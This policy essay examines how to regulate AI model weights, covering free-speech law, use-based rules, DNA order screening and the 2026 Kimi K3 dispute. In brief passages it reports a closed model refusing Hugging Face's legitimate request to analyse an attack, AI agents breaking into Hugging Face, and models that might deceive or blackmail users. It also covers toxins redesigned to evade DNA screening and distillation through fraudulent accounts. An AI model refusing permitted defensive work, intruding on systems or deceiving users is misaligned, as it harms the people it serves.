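|---|---|---|
| As conduct, like selling a machine | A rational connection to a legitimate aim | Survives |
| As partly speech and partly function (intermediate scrutiny) | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and no more restriction of speech than that aim requires | Could survive if it covers only dangerous abilities and has fair procedures |
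| As pure speech (strict scrutiny) | A compelling aim and a narrowly drawn law, plus the heavy burden on prior restraints | Probably fails, except perhaps for the most dangerous models |

The cases on encryption and DVDs make the middle row the safest to plan for. A developer might win more protection by publishing weights so that researchers can study how the model works, because purpose and audience matter under Krause's test. But anyone else who downloaded the file could still run it.

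### Keeping a forbidden file at home

Free speech law can also limit possession rules. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films that police had found in his home. It held that the state may not try to control people's thoughts by controlling what they read or watch at home. Later rulings let governments ban selling, importing and transporting obscene material, even for private use, so the right to keep it at home does not include a right to supply it.

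In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court ruled six to three that states may punish private possession of sexual images of children. Ohio wanted to protect the children rather than the viewer's morals. Punishing possession reduces the demand for abuse and gives people a reason to destroy images that continue to harm the children in them.

Neither case fits the weights of a hacking model well. *Osborne* depends on the harm done in making and keeping the images, but training such a model need not hurt anyone. *Stanley* protects private thought, but a ban on a hacking model would target what its holder could do to other people's computers. A footnote in *Stanley* is more relevant because it states that the ruling doesn't affect laws against possessing guns, drugs or stolen goods, and leaves open whether a state may ban other kinds of recorded material. A government would compare the weights to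 a gun, while a holder who used the model only to ask questions would compare them to a private library. The government would have the better argument if the ban covered only models with a proven dangerous ability, but its case would be weaker if the ban covered all large models.

An American copy of Britain's image-generator offence would be closer to *Osborne* when it covered a model trained on photographs of real abuse. The government would have a harder case against a model trained only on lawful pictures, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made abuse images produced without involving a real child.

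### Safeguards from film censorship

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even before it is settled whether weights are speech. A licensing system without them might fail its first court challenge, and the protections would still limit arbitrary licensing decisions if courts later found that weights are not speech.

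The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and was convicted even though the state admitted that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set three conditions for film censorship:

- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law doesn't protect it.
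- The censor may hold up the film before the court rules only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must decide promptly.

Maryland rewrote its law to comply, and its board kept reviewing films until 1981, so a state can meet these conditions and still require licenses. But under *Freedman*, officials who want to refuse a license have to sue, whereas a dynamite seller who is refused one has to appeal.

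Some licences that affect speech don't have to meet all three *Freedman* conditions. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without meeting them, because the city didn't judge what people planned to say. Officials only needed clear standards, and courts had to be able to review their decisions. A government would argue that a test of hacking ability is similarly neutral. A developer could reply that a test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen judges the content of its answers. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a well-designed licence for releasing models even if the First Amendment applies.

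Deadlines would be the hardest part. In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14 days to go to court after seizing allegedly obscene imports, and gave the trial court 60 days to decide. The same limits would delay a model by at most 74 days, more than half of the recent four-month lag between open and closed models. A judge can watch a film in an afternoon, but officials may need weeks to remove a model's safeguards and test it. They would probably have to start testing before the developer was ready to publish, or they might have no evidence by the time they had to go to court.

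The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

### Europe's balancing test

European human rights law restricts licensing less. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas. A state can also restrict expression for purposes such as national security and preventing crime, if the law is clear and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints especially carefully but doesn't presume them unlawful.

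In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights considered British orders that stopped newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. It accepted the orders for the period before the book went on sale in the United States in July 1987, but not afterwards, when anyone could import a copy. A European government that refused to license a model would probably find its refusal just as hard to defend once someone abroad had published an equivalent.

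## Are rules on use enough, and can they work once weights are public?

Rules on use raise fewer free speech problems than requiring a licence to publish weights, because a state can punish a break-in without deciding whether the software used in it is speech. Rules on use also don't require a list of dangerous models. Many technology companies and investors want governments to punish harmful uses of weights rather than regulate the weights themselves.

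### The case for punishing the act

American law already makes it a crime to break into a computer, defraud someone by email or build a biological weapon, whatever tools the offender uses. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes someone who hits another person with a hammer but sets no special rules on making hammers. The firm thinks rules on developing models would burden small companies without changing whether a fraudster is liable. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, takes the same position.

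Supporters also argue that harm depends on context. A request to find a flaw in a program may come from its owner or from a thief, and testing before release can't show which. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), a regulator would struggle to predict what a system will do with a tool that didn't exist when officials certified it. The commentary recommends continuous checks on AI in real use, much as society regulates driving and medicine. But states license drivers and doctors before they start, so the comparison supports checks beforehand as well as punishment afterwards.

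Nobody can undo the publication of model weights. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that published weights are already all over the world, so restricting them would deny Chinese laboratories little and would burden researchers and defenders. Supporters of licensing agree that publication is irreversible, and conclude that the state must act before it happens. Stout's argument is strong for a model that anyone can already download, but it applies much less to one that only its developer has.

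### When a rule on use covers nearly everyone

Some use rules regulate ordinary use as well as crime, so they are less light than they sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. Legislators in at least a dozen states proposed bills with the same framework.

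The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could include small steps towards a larger one. A firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because the algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. Using a language model to draft the job description might also have counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, although the bill exempted firms that federal rules class as small. A medium-sized firm would still have had to answer technical questions that AI researchers find difficult. The bill would have put the paperwork on thousands of AI developers' customers, rather than on the few developers who would do it under a rule on models.

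The example is a good argument against HB 1709 but a weaker one against use rules in general. In June 2025 Texas adopted a much narrower law, in force since January 2026, which forbids developing or deploying AI with certain intents, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Such a law requires almost nothing of a firm advertising a job.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objection, which also applies to narrow laws, is that users can seldom tell when training has produced a model that deceives people, and they may be its victims. A rule on use makes little sense when the danger is that the model will blackmail its user. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and examine how they train, guard and test their models. That would cover the largest American developers, but an American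 law based on spending would have little power over a company like Moonshot, whose weights Americans can download.

### Harm that punishment can't repair

In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. American prosecutors charged six officers in October 2020, but they were in Russia. The law on use clearly prohibited the attack but did not prevent it. Shavell's work on liability suggests that the threat of later punishment does little to deter offenders who expect to escape or could never pay for the harm.

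Controls on weights wouldn't have stopped Russian military intelligence either, since a state can train its own models or steal someone else's. The gap in use rules matters more for people who could do serious harm only with a model's help. If a small group started an epidemic, people would already have died by the time anyone was convicted.

So a rule on use for the worst harms has to stop the act before it succeeds. If the police can't watch every computer, some company that the attacker depends on has to notice the attempt.

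### Companies between a model and its misuse

Several kinds of company can interrupt misuse without controlling who has the weights.

| Company | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that hosts a model | Requests and answers, if it looks at them | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Cloud firm that rents out servers | The customer's identity, payments and amount of hardware | Usually, what the customer runs |
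| Business that uses a model | What its own staff do | Everyone else |
| Payment service | Who sells access and who pays | Free downloads and many cryptocurrency payments |
| Supplier of physical inputs | The order and the buyer | Hacking, fraud and fake images |

Stout thinks the companies that provide access can prevent misuse most cheaply, because they see how customers open accounts, how they pay and what patterns their requests follow. Anthropic says the three Chinese developers it accused of distillation collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found the accounts, but monitoring is difficult because they averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily match. A company therefore has to spot the connection between accounts, which it can do only while customers use its own service.

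Cloud firms know less about what customers do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

Payment companies can help limit misuse when it is run as a business. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails and found that three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods in their study. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people, partly because of pressure from payment companies. The pressure worked because the site needed to take money from its customers, which someone running a free model on their own computer doesn't need to do.

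### Screening orders for DNA

A model might explain how to make a virus, but someone still has to make it. Researchers who need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a company that makes DNA to order. The company can check the order regardless of whether the customer got the idea from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

Screening begins with software that compares the ordered DNA sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so the software also translates the order into protein. It does this in six ways, because a cell could start reading at any of three positions on either of the two strands. If the closest match is dangerous, an employee asks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. The company can then refuse the order and tell the authorities.

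Many large gene synthesis suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members say they have about 80% of the world's capacity. But a company that screens has to pay staff to do it and delays some honest customers, so a competitor that doesn't screen can be cheaper and faster. A buyer can also split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees all of it.

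Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system in 2024, with the FBI's approval, by trying to order disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent them. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft also reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI protein-design software could rewrite toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

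US rules on screening have weakened since 2024. That year, the White House issued a framework that would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. It relied on suppliers to declare that they complied. The requirement would not have bound an attacker without federal funding, so the hope was that suppliers would screen everyone's orders to keep their federally funded customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but they had still not done so at the start of 2026.

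No general US federal law required DNA suppliers to screen their orders, although the pathogen rules covered anyone who held DNA that could produce certain listed viruses. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening and test whether suppliers do it properly. The European Commission had proposed compulsory checks a month earlier, as part of its Biotech Act. Britain has issued voluntary guidance.

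A legal duty to screen orders would remove the advantage of DNA suppliers that don't, and a shared record of suspicious orders would make it harder to split such an order among several suppliers. Neither measure would help against machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, unless the machines also screen. Hacking has no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection.

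### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument about use became urgent in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported that it was the largest open-weight model so far. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models. But British and American government testers found that it performed well below other frontier models at hacking, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

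American officials had considered restricting Chinese models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it.
- Security agencies could publish a warning that would discourage American companies from using the models.
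- An executive order could let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over technology supply chains.

Officials who feared for innovation stopped all four, but some of them had since left, and Kimi K3 revived the effort. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that did this. Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable had probably come out too late to matter. The dates support him, because the June export directive left customers with only about 18 days of access to Fable before Kimi K3 appeared. Moonshot could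 still have learned from older Claude models.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people can find flaws in an open model. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Many of them sell chips, hosting or software that benefits from free models.

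Google and OpenAI joined within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in *Our position on open-weights models* that he had ever advocated a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access always favours defenders, because a model might quickly help someone make a virus, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

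Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open competitors faced more obstacles. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Just Security also warned that action against distillation could become an indirect ban, based on unproven accusations against Chinese companies. But it agreed with Amodei about safety tests, and would allow any model that passed them onto the American market. China already makes developers submit models for approval before offering them to its public, though it checks mainly for forbidden content.

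The White House's testing framework states that nothing in it should limit open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), which described the question of Chinese models as "far from resolved". In November the Commerce Department acted on computing power instead, with a new rule that requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A week later the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, and six other firms to the Entity List. It cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). These measures may slow the training of the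 next Chinese model, but they don't affect Americans who download one that has already been released.

### Can a government bar companies from a model that anyone can download?

The Entity List is a poor tool for this purpose. Stout points out that it restricts what Americans send to a company and does not stop them from downloading a file the company has published. This contradicts an Axios report that listing a Chinese laboratory would effectively cut off American access to its models, though some firms might still drop the models to be safe. An order under the president's emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for "informational materials", which courts used in 2020 to block parts of the restrictions on the video app TikTok.

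Congress could pass a new law, as it did against TikTok in 2024. That law forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute the app while a Chinese company controlled it, but didn't punish people for using it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Cutting off American companies' support would eventually make TikTok useless, because the app depends on its servers and regular updates, but a file of weights keeps working without its developer.

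Whether a ban on business use makes sense also depends on whom it is meant to protect. Since late 2025 a defence law has barred the Pentagon from using AI systems from China and certain other countries, as WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains. If a model might contain a hidden flaw or leak data, the Pentagon protects itself by not using it, even if others still do. A hospital or power company could reasonably make the same choice. But if the concern is that criminals will use the model to attack hospitals, forbidding hospitals to use it won't stop them.

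A hosting ban would inconvenience some attackers, because few people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a million American users, of whom 990,000 reach it through hosting companies or employers and 10,000 run their own copies. Of the million, 100 are attackers, and 40 of those use American hosts. A ban cuts off those 40, but 20 of them switch to a foreign host or get their own copy. The ban has then stopped 20 of the 100 attackers and taken the model away from 99% of its users. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes the head of a trade group for nearly 200 startups, who called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

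Foreign hosts would be easy to find, since Chinese cloud companies can offer Kimi K3 on Chinese-made chips. If American hosts instead had to check their customers and look for signs of attacks, the same 40 attackers would face an obstacle and nearly everyone else could keep working. Some of the 40 would still switch to foreign hosts, and the American hosts would have to read requests that businesses may want to keep private.

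### What attackers have used so far

Published cases involve both open and closed models. In July 2025 Ukrainian officials described LameHug, malware they linked with moderate confidence to Russian military hackers. It used Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to generate commands for searching infected computers. The malware sent its requests to a service run through Hugging Face rather than to a copy of the model the hackers had set up themselves, so a company could have noticed the requests and cut them off.

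The same year, the security firm Cato Networks examined two chatbots that criminals were selling under the name WormGPT. One was built on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok, which the seller accessed through an API. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude, a closed model, in attacks on about 30 organisations.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found their methods faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Its findings support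 the worry about open models, but a ban on them would not affect the trade in resold access.

Nobody knows what share of attacks involves open weights. Anthropic can study its customers' requests and publish what it finds, but a person who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server leaves no record for the developer to study. The known cases therefore probably understate misuse of open models. The evidence is clearer for other kinds of harm. For example, people who make sexual images of children with AI often adapt open image models.

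Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking, according to Just Security, so Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. A ban on business use would have taken that option away from Hugging Face.

### Does restriction drive misuse out of sight?

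Opponents of hosting bans warn that users would move to places that nobody monitors. Something similar happened after 2018, when the FBI seized Backpage, a prostitution advertising website, and Congress made it easier to prosecute such sites. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that the market had moved to platforms abroad and that investigators found it harder to gather tips and evidence. American police could subpoena Backpage, but the foreign sites often ignored their subpoenas.

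An American company that hosts Kimi K3 can likewise answer a subpoena, keep records and close an account. If a ban moved its customers to a host in a country that doesn't cooperate, investigators would lose those records and the chance to stop an attack early. The loss would be smaller if American hosts weren't keeping records or looking for misuse, and no general federal law requires them to do either. The warning also doesn't apply to people who already run a model on their own machines, because no company can see what they do with it now.
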